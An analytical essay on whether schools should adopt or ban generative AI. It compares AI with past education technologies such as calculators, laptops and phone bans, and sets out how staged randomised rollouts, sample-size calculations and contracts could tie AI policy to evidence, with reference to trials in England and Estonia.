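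Many teachers share the parents' concerns. In an NPR/Ipsos poll cited in Walker's *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (2026), 55% of teachers said students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and 57% said it makes it harder to tell what students know. These answers are good evidence of a problem with homework, but they provide little evidence about software that students use in class under a teacher's supervision.

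### Objections to the bans

Some critics think the bans remove useful tools along with harmful ones. Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who heads the Robin Hood Foundation, told Chalkbeat that a blanket ban through middle school was the wrong decision because educators already used these products to give faster feedback. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, raised a similar concern with Walker about students with special needs and those learning English. New York's exemptions partly address Jackson's concern. Buery's is harder to assess because there are few good trials of the products New York switched off.

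Others doubt that schools can carry out the rules. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, describes a ban as technically very difficult because so much software now includes AI. New York has no clear way to enforce its rules. Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, worried that schools and teachers would have to work out "after the fact" whether their software broke them.

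The most serious objection is that students can still use AI at home. Los Angeles has no policy for personal devices, although its filter applies when a student signs in to a district account. Asked about cheating at home, Samuels said New York would continue to support teachers and talk to parents.

In the study of the mathematics platform ALEKS, the signs of harm appeared among older students who had worked unsupervised. A rule about classroom software barely affects unsupervised use, particularly in high school. The rule should have more effect on young children if they use chatbots mainly for work their teachers assign. New York and Los Angeles also let teachers keep using AI, although a Turkish trial found that students became less motivated when their teachers had a chatbot.

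Sam Illingworth, who writes the newsletter *Slow AI*, argues that a school ban removes only supervised use of AI. *My Six-Year-Old Told Me to Say No to AI* (Illingworth, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 31% of Black and Hispanic teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, compared with 22% of White teenagers. Under a ban, children whose parents know little about AI may lose the only guidance they had. That is plausible, but it assumes that schools were giving useful guidance, and more than half of the teachers in the NPR/Ipsos poll said their school had given them no guidance on how to handle AI.

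### Evidence from phone bans

Few researchers have measured what happens when schools withdraw a technology, and neither England's ban on calculators in tests nor South Korea's reversal on AI textbooks left a good comparison group. Phone bans offer better evidence because schools introduced them at different times.

At New York's announcement, Jabari Brisport, a state senator and former mathematics teacher, said legislators had more than a decade of research on the harm from smartphones and social media when they banned phones in the state's schools. He said he was glad the city was not waiting another decade to act on AI. But research on whether phones harm children is different from research on whether banning them at school helps.

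The best-known early study of phone bans is *Ill Communication* (2016), by the economists Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy. They compared changes in exam results after schools banned phones with changes at schools that had not yet done so, using data from 91 schools in four English cities. Results rose by about 0.06 standard deviations on average, with a gain of about 0.14 among the lowest-achieving pupils and none among the highest-achieving.

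Those bans mostly date from before smartphones were common, and schools that introduced them may have tightened discipline in other ways. Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors (2020) used a similar method in Sweden and found no gain.

David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025) studied a phone ban in a large Florida district, comparing schools where students had used phones heavily before the ban with schools where they had used them less. Suspensions rose in the first year, especially among Black students, and then began to fall. Test scores improved in the second year, by about one percentile on the spring tests, or roughly 0.03 SD for an average student. Unexcused absences also fell, which may explain much of the gain in scores. Phone use fell in both groups, so the comparison could miss any benefit they shared.

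A national American working paper found even less benefit. According to Illingworth, the researchers used location data to study schools that lock students' phones in pouches. Phone use fell substantially, but the average effects on test scores were consistently close to zero. They found little evidence of a change in attendance and no clear improvement in students' reported attention or online bullying. An average near zero could still include small gains that appear later, as in Florida.

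These studies suggest that a phone ban raises scores by between 0 and 0.06 SD. A ban may also have benefits that test scores don't measure. Samuels said New York's ban had led to many more conversations at recess and in the cafeteria, which parents may value regardless of grades. The timing in Florida is a warning for the AI moratorium, because New York's coalition will report after about eight months. A study of Florida's phone ban at that stage would have found more suspensions and no clear gain in scores.

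### How AI differs from phones

Phones mainly distract students from lessons, whereas AI is often part of the lesson. When a school locks phones away, the teacher can carry on as planned. A teacher who loses access to Amira, an AI reading tutor, has to find another way for 25 children to practise reading aloud. Children may learn more if the replacement is time with an adult, and less if it is a worksheet they cannot read.

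A phone ban also covers most of the behaviour it is meant to prevent, which is phone use during school hours. Much of the worry about AI concerns homework, which a classroom ban does not cover. The small effects of phone bans therefore do not show how large or small the effects of an AI ban could be.

Losing a chatbot can immediately lower students' marks on work they used to do with its help, even if they learn as much as before or more. A district that looked only at those marks could conclude that its ban had failed.

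## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of the eight cases, schools or governments acted before anyone had good evidence of the technology's effect on learning. The cases differ in who decided, what the technology was for and how much anyone found out afterwards. The table gives the approximate number of years from a programme's launch, or from when a tool became common, to the first version of a sound causal study.

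| Case | Who decided | Stated purpose | Years to first sound causal study | Main result | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculators | Teachers, encouraged by their professional bodies | Less time on sums, more on ideas | None: short trials came before wide classroom use | No general harm over weeks or months | Partly: England banned them from tests at age 11 |
| Internet connections (E-Rate) | US Congress | Better learning, equal access | About 4 | More classrooms online, no clear rise in scores | No, but under review |
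| Lessons in judging websites | Librarians and teachers | Telling good sources from bad | About 17, and then for a rival method | Students can learn lateral reading in hours | Gradually |
| Learning management systems | Districts and universities | Mostly keeping and sharing records | No such study yet | Effect on learning unknown | No |
| Laptops (Peru) | National government | Learning by exploring | About 4 | Average effect close to zero | No; Sweden has put money back into books |
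| Practice software | Mostly school districts | Higher reading and mathematics scores | No clear starting date | Small gains in typical use, larger ones with staff support | No |
| South Korea's AI textbooks | Education ministry | More equal education, less private tutoring | No such study yet | Most students never logged in | Yes, after one semester |
| Generative AI | Students and individual teachers | None at first | About 2 | Better work with it, mixed results without it | Partly, in New York and Los Angeles |

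### Four patterns and their exceptions

The most familiar lesson from these cases is that access alone does not produce learning. The E-Rate and the laptops in Peru and Sweden fit this lesson well. Practice software fits too, since the same program helped students much more in schools that had someone to run the sessions. South Korea's textbooks and learning management systems provide no evidence either way, because nobody measured what students learned.

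School internet in Peru is the main exception. Teacher training was officially part of the national programme, but Kho and colleagues note that it got little emphasis in practice, and scores rose anyway. The computer-trained teachers whom schools later hired could have produced the gains, but schools never use technology in isolation, so if that kind of explanation is always allowed, no result could count against the pattern. A testable version is that buying equipment alone rarely raises scores noticeably in the first few years. Peru's first-year gains were so small that most studies would have missed them.

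Typical use also tends to fall short of intended use. This was true of calculators in lessons around 1980, parents' online accounts, practice software and South Korea's textbooks. Students who said they often checked websites rarely did so when tested. Peru's laptops are a partial exception, because students used them a lot, though often for games and music. The E-Rate records show who had a connection but not who used it.

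Generative AI is the clear exception, since students use it far more than their schools planned. In the OECD's 2025 PISA test of 15-year-olds, 46% of students in OECD countries said they used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. The share in Estonia was 58%, according to Estonian World's *Estonia remains among the world’s best education systems in PISA 2025*.

Yet Estonia's official programme, AI Leap, started slowly. It was meant to give about 20,000 students AI learning applications from September 2025, according to Eurydice, a European network that describes national school systems. Apolitical reports that by March 2026, 7,700 students had activated accounts and just under half of those used the app each week. So fewer than one in five of the intended students used it weekly, although it had been open to all of them for only about two months.

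Another possible common feature is that a tool that does the work can replace the practice that builds skill. Only calculators and generative AI are good tests of this, because an internet connection or an online gradebook does not do a student's exercises, and practice software makes students do them. Calculators did no general harm, but children who struggled with multiplication did worse after using them. In Turkey, students who practised with a plain chatbot learned less, while in Sierra Leone, students learned more in lessons that teachers had built around one. These results show that a tool can replace practice, but they don't show how often this happens.

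In the PISA results, students who used AI for tasks such as summarising texts or drafting assignments scored about 20 points lower in science, but weaker students may rely on it more. We therefore can't tell from these results how often AI use harms learning.

Sound evidence usually comes after the money is spent. This was true of the E-Rate, learning management systems and South Korea, and of website checklists if teachers' time counts as money. Cristia and colleagues ran the first large trial of One Laptop per Child when many countries were already buying the laptops. Calculators are an exception, as is Mindspark, which researchers tested in after-school centres before trying it in government schools. Even early evidence can make no difference. Israel's disappointing results with classroom computers were available years before Peru ordered its laptops. Many students and teachers started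 with free versions of chatbots, so there was no purchase to delay until evidence was available.

### Justin Reich's claim

In the article that Stuff republished, Reich writes that he knows of no local or national school system that was quick to adopt a new digital technology and whose students gained lasting benefits from it. One school system would refute this if it had brought a new technology into most of its schools within a few years and its students were still doing better years later than similar students without it. Reich may not have encountered an example partly because few researchers have followed students for that long.

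A programme in rural China comes closest. Between 2004 and 2007 the government gave schools in 2,445 counties DVD players and satellite receivers, as well as computer rooms in middle schools. Some of the country's best teachers recorded lessons, which pupils watched in class while their own teachers supervised. The programme was meant for more than 100 million pupils and cost 11.1 billion yuan.

*The Effect of Computer-Assisted Learning on Students' Long-Term Development* (Bianchi, Lu and Song, 2020) compared people young enough to have had these lessons in middle school with slightly older people from the same counties. Because counties joined in different years, the researchers could also separate the programme's effects from changes that affected all of rural China at once. Seven to ten years later, people who had received the lessons were ahead by 0.18 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in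 Chinese, and had stayed in education 0.85 years longer. Schools seem to have used the equipment heavily. According to the programme's administrators, who had reason to report high use, only 1% of schools with computer rooms used them for less than five hours a week.

People who had the lessons earned 59% more than others from their county, which is hard to believe because an extra 0.85 years of school would normally raise earnings far less. If other help reached the same counties on the same schedule, it could have inflated all the estimates. The average may also combine large gains in the remotest places with none elsewhere.

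Still, if the test results are even roughly right, Reich's claim is wrong as he states it. He could reply that better teaching produced the gains, and Bianchi and colleagues agree that the recorded lessons mattered most. But the pupils could see those teachers only because of the technology. Bianchi and colleagues' study first appeared in January 2019, more than a decade after the rollout ended, so China also fits the pattern of late evidence.

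Estonia is another possible counterexample, but nobody can say how its students would have done without computers and the internet, because every school got them at about the same time. According to Education Estonia's *How it all began?*, the Tiger Leap programme put computers in every school by 2000 and connected them all to the internet by 2001. It also provided basic teacher training and courseware in Estonian. The country is now in the top ten in all three main PISA subjects, according to the OECD. Japan and South Korea score higher, and South Korea has just abandoned its own large digital project.

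Mooresville moved quickly and did better in mathematics, but the evidence covers one district for five years, and the reading gains had shrunk by the end. Peru's gains from school internet access lasted, but the country took more than a decade to connect its schools.

Reich's broader expectations hold up better than his absolute claim. In the Ryan Institute on Complexity's podcast *Why AI Might Not Change Education Much at All (with Justin Reich)* (2026), he says that gains from school technology are usually modest and that what works probably takes 10 or 20 years to develop. He also expects the benefits to go mostly to affluent students, but the evidence for this is mixed. The Chinese programme served poor rural pupils and ASSISTments helped weaker students most, while Mooresville's poorest students showed no measurable gains.

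### Selection, purpose and time

These cases may be on the list partly because they disappointed. Controversial projects attract more long-term research than everyday tools such as the photocopier. Good results are also easy to find outside the best-known cases. *Persistence of learning gains from computer assisted learning*, for example, reports a randomised trial in 72 rural Chinese schools in which a year and a half of practice software raised mathematics scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

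However, selection also makes technology look better, because of publication bias and because companies publicise their best schools. Brookings' *How to avoid past edtech pitfalls* looks more widely at attempts to expand school technology in low- and middle-income countries and also finds little lasting impact, though it calls this a back-of-the-envelope evaluation. The cases are good evidence about how things go wrong and right, but they can't be used to estimate odds. If six of eight disappointed, that would not mean AI had a 75% chance of disappointing.

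Test scores may also fail to measure what a technology was bought to do. In a trial in Peru by Malamud, Cueto and colleagues (2019), home internet improved children's digital skills but not their mathematics or reading, so whether it succeeded depends on what it was for. It is fair to judge a technology by the purpose its buyers gave at the time. Learning management systems were bought mostly for record-keeping, which test scores measure poorly. But the E-Rate's supporters and South Korea's ministry promised better learning, so their programs should be judged on learning even if they emphasize other purposes once the results are in.

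Effects that tests don't measure can also be negative. The Hechinger Report found that the time Mooresville students spent reading books fell by more than four minutes a day between the start of the laptop programme and 2011, while it rose by two minutes in neighbouring counties.

The objection about time is harder to answer. Gains from Peru's internet and Mooresville's laptops were much larger after several years than at first. But Peru's laptops and North Carolina's school internet showed no sign of a late improvement after ten years or more. Where gains grew, something else was changing too, such as the number of trained teachers. An administrator who asks for more time should be able to point to what is changing in lessons. With AI, teachers also have to adapt to a product that may be quite different by the time they have learned to use it.

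### How AI gets into schools

AI resembles different earlier cases depending on how students get it. A chatbot that a ministry or district supplies is most like South Korea's textbooks, and the first thing to check is whether anyone uses it. An AI tutor inside an exercise program is practice software with better explanations. Lessons about AI, like the website checklists, may give sensible advice that turns out to be wrong. A general chatbot on a school laptop, much like the laptop itself, has no set place in the curriculum. Unsupervised students largely decide for themselves what to do with a chatbot, as they do with internet access at home.

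The comparison with earlier purchases is weakest for unsupervised use. Reich and the journalist Jesse Dukes explain the idea of an arrival technology in an article for Phi Delta Kappan (2025), based partly on interviews with 35 American teachers. One of them, a social studies teacher in Oregon, returned from a two-year break to find all her students using the search engine Bing. She eventually worked out, without anyone telling her, that it gave them free access to GPT-4. AI also enters schools through teachers, and through suppliers that add it to products a school chose years ago.

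Calculators were partly an arrival technology, because they were cheap and fitted in a pocket. Phones and Wikipedia were too, but they spread over years, which gave schools time to make rules. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about 60 days, and most American secondary students already had a device they could use it on.

Effects are also harder to measure when students everywhere start using a technology in the same winter, each in their own way. Researchers normally need to know what the technology is, how students are supposed to use it, and which schools started when. If all schools start at once, there are no later schools to compare with earlier ones. The ALEKS study instead compared problems that were easy to paste into a chatbot with problems that were not, but few subjects allow such a comparison.

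Reich and Dukes add that schools can remove a technology after it arrives, as they are now doing by locking phones away. Phones are easier to remove than chatbots, however, because a teacher can see a phone, while an essay written at home with a chatbot may look like any other.

### Is a chatbot like a calculator?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called ChatGPT "a calculator for words". *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) makes the comparison more carefully, calling generative AI "more disruptive, but not conceptually different". On this view, teachers have the same choices as before. They can set tasks the tool does badly, teach students to use it well, or test some skills in a room without it.

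This is sound advice about testing. Calculators never removed the need to decide what students should be able to do alone, and Inframethodology's *Calculators, Screwdrivers, and Other Tools* points out that exams such as the SAT still restrict which calculator functions students may use. But the analogy is much weaker when people use it to argue that AI will do little harm because calculators did little.

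A calculator does only the arithmetic in a problem. To find how many 52-seat coaches 380 people need, a pupil with a calculator still has to see that the problem calls for dividing 380 by 52, and then realise that 7.3 means eight coaches. A chatbot takes the whole question as the teacher wrote it and returns "eight", with an explanation the pupil can copy.

In *The calculator analogy*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe this difference using three stages: framing the problem, transforming the information and interpreting the result. A calculator automates the middle stage, and a chatbot can do all three. Voinea and colleagues also describe early research on chatbots as generally positive, citing four meta-analyses. One appears to be Wang and Fan's paper, which a journal later retracted, but the point about the stages does not depend on that paper.

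Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, argues that calculators were safe because students learned the basics first and because the device could only calculate, so students still had to set up problems and explain results themselves. The second reason is more convincing, because children in the English CAN project skipped the standard written methods yet later did about as well as others. But they got a lot of practice with numbers in other ways, so Osano may still be right that children have to build the skill somehow before they hand it over to a device.

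Critics also stress chatbots' errors. Rodriguez Louro (2025) points out in *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'* that a calculator gives 111 for 888 ÷ 8 every time. A chatbot, by contrast, can make things up and sound sure of them, and a student new to the topic often can't tell. Such errors are now rare in school mathematics but more likely in an essay on local history. The amount of work a chatbot can do will probably remain a problem after most of the errors are gone.

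Rodriguez Louro's other objections include the treatment of low-paid workers who screen training data, and the demand for power and water. A school might refuse to use AI for these reasons, but they don't affect whether calculator research can predict what students will learn. Her point about bias towards mainstream English does affect this, because a chatbot that treats other varieties of English as mistakes would give some students worse feedback.

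Calculators also stayed the same long enough to study. Hembree could combine 13 years of experiments because the devices in all of them did much the same arithmetic. Chatbots change faster, so a trial of a chatbot's hints may have tested a version that students can no longer get.

The history of calculators is reassuring partly because schools used them so little. In the early 1980s most American elementary teachers kept them out of mathematics lessons, so most children still practised on paper in class, whatever they did at home. Children's arithmetic skills held up under those conditions. Nobody has seen what happens to students' writing when most of them have a chatbot from the start and can use it for nearly every assignment.

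## How AI policy in schools can be tied to evidence

A school system can find out whether an AI tool helps students by giving it to randomly chosen schools first, then testing students in all schools without letting them use the tool during the test. Many systems already introduce technology in stages, so they would mainly need to add a lottery and a test, and wait for the results. Most districts are too small to do this, because reliably detecting a gain of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 200 schools. England, Estonia and the United States each have parts of a system for evaluating tools this way, but results rarely determine whether more schools adopt a tool.

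### Staged rollouts in random order

Suppose 50 schools want an AI mathematics tutor for their seventh-graders. The education office probably can't train all the teachers at once, so some schools will have to wait. If officials draw lots to decide which 25 schools start this September, the 25 that start a year later are a fair comparison group.

In June, seventh-graders in all 50 schools take the same mathematics test without the tutor. An unassisted test is essential because Fesler and colleagues found that students' gains with AI often don't carry over to work without it. The results should include every seventh-grader in the first 25 schools, even those who never logged in.

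Officials should also decide before the start what result would end or extend the programme. *PowerUp!* (Dong and Maynard, 2013), a guide to planning such studies, recommends first choosing the smallest effect that would matter in practice. This depends largely on cost, so smaller classes have to achieve much more than cheap software. For a tutor that costs $15 per student, the rule might be to extend it if the first group is at least 0.05 SD ahead, drop it if that group is behind, and make the second group wait another year if the result is in between. A written rule makes it harder to search for a favourable subgroup afterwards.

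The comparison ends when the second group of schools starts. This is a weakness because the gains from school internet in Peru took five years to build up. Officials could ask a few schools to wait three years instead of one, though parents there may object.

Students in the waiting schools may use chatbots at home. If the tutor raises scores by 0.1 SD, and 40% of them get the same benefit from a free chatbot, the measured gap will be only 0.06 SD. This smaller gap is the right figure for deciding whether to pay for the tutor, but it is harder to detect.

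### How many schools a trial needs

Dong and Maynard give a formula for the smallest effect that a trial can reliably detect when whole schools start or wait together:

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √{[ρ(1 − B) + (1 − ρ)(1 − W) ÷ n] ÷ [P(1 − P) × J]}

J is the number of schools, n the number of students tested in each, and P the share of schools that start first. ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. Earlier scores explain a share B of the variation between schools and a share W of the variation within them. The multiplier of 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the usual 5% significance level, and the multiplier is slightly higher when there are few schools.

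Hedges and Hedberg, in *Intraclass Correlation Values for Planning Group Randomized Trials in Education*, provide values of ρ for American schools. A plausible set of assumptions is that 15% of the variation lies between schools, earlier scores explain 60% of that and 50% of the rest, half the schools start first, and each school tests 100 students. The calculation then runs as follows:

- between schools: 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06
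- within schools: 0.85 × 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.00425
- smallest detectable effect: 2.8 × √(0.06425 ÷ 0.25J) ≈ 1.42 ÷ √J

| Schools | Smallest effect reliably detected | Chance that the group with the better tool or method scores higher, if the true difference is 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 SD | 81% |
| 50 | 0.20 SD | 92% |
| 200 | 0.10 SD | over 99% |
| 800 | 0.05 SD | over 99% |

A trial needs four times as many schools to detect an effect half as large. Testing more students in each school hardly helps, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between schools. With 50 schools, testing 25 students in each instead of 100 raises the smallest detectable effect only from 0.20 to 0.22 standard deviations, so a trial can save money by testing fewer students. Accounting for students' earlier scores matters much more, because without them a trial would need about 124 schools instead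 of 50 to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

A planner who treated the 5,000 students in 50 schools as if each had been assigned separately would expect the trial to detect effects as small as about 0.06 SD, when the real limit is 0.20 SD. *New Empirical Evidence*, a paper on trial design published by the research organisation MDRC, cites a finding that many government-sponsored education studies were too small because their designers had not properly accounted for such factors.

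A district that randomly assigns 20 schools to use or not use a tool can't reliably detect the gains of 0.03 to 0.1 standard deviations (SD) that practice software usually brings. It could join nine similar districts and randomly assign all 200 schools. It could also randomly assign students within each school, which removes differences between schools from the comparison. With 2,000 students, that design would detect a gain of about 0.08 SD. But classmates can share a tool, and a teacher can't reorganise lessons around software that only half the class has.

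A small trial may still be worth running, as the last column of the table shows. If a tool either raises or lowers scores by 0.1 SD, a district with 20 schools that decides whether to use it by which group scores higher will choose correctly about four times in five. That is below the standard of evidence for journal publication, but much better than guessing.

### The cost of waiting

Supporters of rapid adoption can fairly say that caution also has a downside, since students go without a tool that might have helped them. A simple calculation compares that downside with the harm from adopting a tool that turns out to be bad for students.

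Suppose an AI tool will be in use for five years. It either adds 0.1 SD a year to what students learn or subtracts 0.1 SD, and p is the chance that it helps. The average gain to expect in a year of use is then 0.1 × (2p − 1). One option is to give the tool to everyone now and keep it. The other is to give it to a tenth of students for one year, find out whether it works, and then either extend it to everyone for the remaining four years or drop it. Averaged over all students, the expected gains in SD are:

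adopt now: 5 × 0.1 × (2p − 1) = p − 0.5

trial first: 0.1 × 0.1 × (2p − 1) + 4 × 0.1 × p = 0.42p − 0.01

| Chance that the tool helps | Adopt now | Trial first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 84% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The two options are equal when 0.58p = 0.49, or p ≈ 0.84. Below that, the trial is better, because the harm avoided by dropping a bad tool after a year outweighs the benefit lost to the delay. Few AI tools for students have evidence good enough to justify 84% confidence. The trial also does better than a permanent ban, which has an expected gain of zero, whenever the chance of benefit is above about 2%.

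The threshold depends on the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes one of them.

| Changed assumption | Adopting now is better above |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| The trial takes two years | 73% |
| The tool is useful for only two years | 68% |
| The tool is useful for ten years | 92% |
| The trial gives the right answer 80% of the time | 71% |
| The possible harm is half the possible benefit | 73% |
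| Half the students start first, not a tenth | 90% |

Two other changes would reverse the result. If the tool cost nothing and could not harm anyone, waiting would only delay the benefit. In practice, even a useless tool takes money and lesson time that would have gone to something else. And if a district could adopt the tool everywhere, detect any harm within a year and withdraw it, immediate adoption would be better whenever benefit was more likely than harm. But a loss of 0.1 SD would be hard to detect without schools to compare, and districts seldom withdraw a product quickly once teachers have built lessons around it.

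The calculation also leaves out privacy, enjoyment and anything else tests don't measure. Real effects may be close to zero, in which case the choice hardly matters for learning. The calculation is most useful for showing what someone would have to believe to justify skipping the trial.

### Evidence tiers in US law

American law already has a scale for evidence. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, the main federal law on schools, defines four tiers.

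| Tier | What it takes |
|---|---|
| 1, strong | One well-run randomised trial with a significant favourable result |
| 2, moderate | One well-run comparison of similar groups, without random assignment, with a significant favourable result |
| 3, promising | One study that finds a significant favourable correlation after adjusting for differences between users and others |
| 4, rationale | Research that gives a reason to expect a benefit, plus continuing efforts to study the effect |

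Districts need evidence from one of the top three tiers to spend certain federal money for struggling schools. The fourth tier is enough for many other federal programmes, and districts spending their own money do not have to meet any tier. Almost any AI company can write the rationale that the fourth tier requires, so that tier excludes very few products.

Even the top tier requires only one favourable study, and a company that runs several trials of a useless product may get one by chance. Under the department's guidance, significant negative findings can count against a product, but trials that found no significant effect would not. A better rule would require companies to list every study they had started. The tiers also depend little on effect size, so a precise trial that found an effect of 0.02 SD could outrank a study with a weaker design that found 0.2 SD.

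Accelerate, a nonprofit evaluating AI products in fourteen states, designed its studies to meet the second tier. It chose companies whose products schools were already using and paired each with an independent research partner. The results should therefore be more trustworthy than companies' own case studies, but they may be too favourable to guide a district starting from nothing. If the districts had drawn lots to decide who started first, the same effort could have produced evidence for the top tier.

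### Cuts to federal research

The US government has reduced its capacity to produce such evidence. In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled 89 contracts of the Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research arm, and put their total value at $881 million. A month later the department announced that it would cut nearly half its staff, and the institute lost about 90% of its employees.

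This body paid for the national trial of reading and mathematics software and for the Maine trial of ASSISTments. Critics had long complained that its studies were slow, and the products in the software trial were several years old by the time the results were reported. But the trial found no significant benefit from products whose makers had volunteered them for testing. Companies have little reason to pay for a study like that, and even less reason to publish it.

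Foundations can fill part of the gap, and a staged rollout can be cheap when it uses tests students already take. Somebody still has to persuade ten districts to draw lots together and use the same test. A single district gains little from organising this for the others, which is a good argument for public funding.

### Trials in England

England has a more direct arrangement, in which the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) pays independent teams to run randomised trials in schools. The EEF, which also reviewed the research on calculators, invited secondary schools to join three trials of generative AI on November 27, 2026, as its *EEF launches three landmark studies* describes.

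In the first study, Year 9 pupils (aged 13 to 14) will do mathematics homework for six weeks with either Gemini's Guided Learning or their usual support, then take an assessment in class. In the second, Year 10 pupils will revise science with a chatbot in guided mode, with one in standard mode, or without AI, then take an unaided test one to two weeks later. In the third, Year 9 pupils will learn biology with or without AI and take another test about three weeks later. Researchers will also examine how well the pupils judge when to leave a task to AI.

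These designs avoid several faults of earlier research. All three have a comparison group, and at least two of them test pupils after a delay. The science trial can separate the effect of a chatbot from that of its guided mode, which few studies have done.

These trials may be too small to detect modest gains. The mathematics trial is recruiting up to 51 schools. If it assigns whole schools, it could reliably detect a gain of about 0.2 SD or more on the assumptions used above, and a smaller true gain might look like no effect. The science trial is recruiting up to 63 schools but has to split its pupils among three groups, and the biology trial is recruiting up to 20 schools. Assigning classes or pupils within schools would make all three trials more precise.

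The trials will take place in spring and summer 2027, more than four years after ChatGPT's release. They will last weeks, so they can show which uses of AI look promising but not how using it throughout secondary school affects pupils. Schools will not have to act on the results.

### Conditions in contracts

A district could tie its contract to evidence by buying licences for one year and renewing them only if the schools that started first beat the agreed threshold. The contract could also require the company to share usage records for every student, give notice before changing the underlying model, and allow the results to be published whatever they are. Companies will agree to such terms more readily before a sale. The terms would be useful even under Florida's new rule, which still allows a district to approve a tool that nobody has studied.

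Some American school districts tie part of what they pay tutoring companies to students' results. For AI products, the payment should depend on how much more students progress in schools with the tool than in schools still waiting for it. If it depended only on the progress of students with the tool, districts would also be paying for what those students would have learned anyway.

Payment by results can also reward luck. Suppose a company earns a bonus if the schools with its product are at least 0.05 SD ahead. A product with no effect would earn the bonus about a third of the time in a district with 20 schools, but only about 8% of the time across 200 schools. Payment by results therefore suits a state or a group of districts much better than a single district, which would benefit more from insisting on a short contract and good data.

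### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia has tried to combine a national AI programme with research from the start. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that 64% to 90% of the country's students were already using commercial tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork. The government wanted to offer them something better for learning. The programme's app runs on ChatGPT, but a student who requests an essay on Greek gods first gets questions about the essay's purpose. Developers regularly test the app against 19 criteria written by educational psychologists, such as whether it prompts students to find their own mistakes.

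From August 2025, every upper secondary teacher could use premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and schools set up groups in which teachers compared methods. About 900 students tried the app that autumn. Other students had to wait for a change in the law in December and got access in late January 2026. The first year had a budget of €4 million, half of it from private partners.

The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, with results due later in 2026. The trial uses standardised tests and students' chat logs, and tracks motivation and persistence. South Korea arranged far less evaluation for its AI textbooks.

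But the app went to all 154 upper secondary schools at once, because the government wanted every student to have the same access, so researchers can't run a long comparison of schools with and without it. They can still answer narrower questions by varying which version students get or how strongly a school encourages them to use it. If half the schools had waited until September, researchers could have detected an effect of about 0.11 SD on the assumptions used above. The waiting students would have lost little, because they would have kept the chatbots they already had, but their use of those chatbots would also have narrowed the measured gap.

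The government also decided to expand the programme before there were any results to measure. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025) shows that in March 2025, six months before the programme began, the government already planned to add vocational schools and new tenth-graders in 2026, another 38,000 students. Ivo Visak, who runs the programme, said in GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that it was "like building a plane while it's flying". He argues for moving quickly because companies will otherwise decide how students use AI, which is reasonable given that most students have started using it without their schools.

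In its second year, the programme has expanded to basic schools, which teach children up to about 16, but it is moving more gradually there. According to *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, it is training their teachers but not yet giving pupils the app. Some people find this too hesitant, but it leaves a chance to open the app to basic schools in random order. Visak also knows of no vocational school that doesn't want to join. If they can't all join at once, a lottery would be a fair way to decide which schools go first.

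OpenAI's role in the research needs scrutiny because it supplies the model behind the app. Its *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* argues that most research relies on narrow signals such as test scores, and presents new measures developed with Tartu and Stanford. A Durham University blog post, *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, expresses suspicion of a company that invents a new measure for its own product. It notes that in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT's study mode, students gained in microeconomics but not in neuroscience. New measures of persistence or study habits could be useful, but the Estonian team should report the standardised test results first and separately.

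AI Leap also commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to assess the programme's risks. The centre listed twelve, including less reliable assessment, extra work for teachers and price rises by a foreign supplier. It advises reassessing the programme's effects regularly because AI changes quickly.

### When models change faster than trials

The most common objection to trials is that AI changes too quickly. If a district assigns an AI tool by lottery in spring and tests students the following June, the company will have replaced the model, perhaps twice, before the results are in. Brookings' *How to avoid past edtech pitfalls as we begin using AI* similarly argues that academic research that takes years is no use to officials who have to decide quickly, and recommends remaining sceptical until faster evidence exists.

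A district will get more lasting answers by testing rules for AI use than by testing a particular chatbot, because findings about students' behaviour should outlast findings about any one chatbot. It could test a rule that students must attempt a problem before opening the chatbot, or a rule on whether they may use AI for homework.

A district's AI subscription includes model updates. If the model changes twice during a year-long trial, the trial still measures the effect of having the subscription for a year, which is close to what the district needs to know. Delaying access for a small group of schools, and choosing a different group each year, would show whether the effect was growing or shrinking as the models improved.

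Rapid change lowers the value of waiting. In the earlier calculation, the threshold falls from 84% to 68% if a tool is useful for only two years, and it would fall further if the trial's results were often out of date. But rapid change also makes a five-year contract a poor choice. If a product changes too quickly for a full trial, a district can run a one-term trial and limit its contracts to one term as well.

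### What teachers can test themselves

Most teachers have to act before any of this happens. In the article that Stuff republished, Justin Reich advises them to tell students that current practice is a best guess, to choose their experiments by subject, and to check the results locally. He cites Eric Timmons, a film teacher in California who encourages students to use AI throughout their projects and isn't worried that they will let it do the work for them, because they love making movies. Reich would be more careful in ninth-grade English, where students first learn to write at secondary school level.

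For the check, he suggests comparing student work from before and after AI. A science teacher who lets students get chatbot feedback on their lab reports would see whether the new reports are better than those from about 2022. A podcast episode, Make It Mindful's *AI Is an Experiment*, calls this approach "local science". It takes little time or money, and it requires teachers to define what a good lab report looks like. It can also reveal things no standardised test would, such as thirty reports with the same conclusion in the same words.

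Comparing old reports with new ones has serious weaknesses as a measure of learning. The new reports may be better only because the chatbot improved them. The students are also different, and those of 2022 had just been through school closures. A teacher who knows which reports are new may give higher marks to the set they hope is better. Even without these problems, a comparison of 30 old reports with 30 new ones has a margin of error of about 0.5 standard deviations either way, so only a very large change would be clearly detectable.

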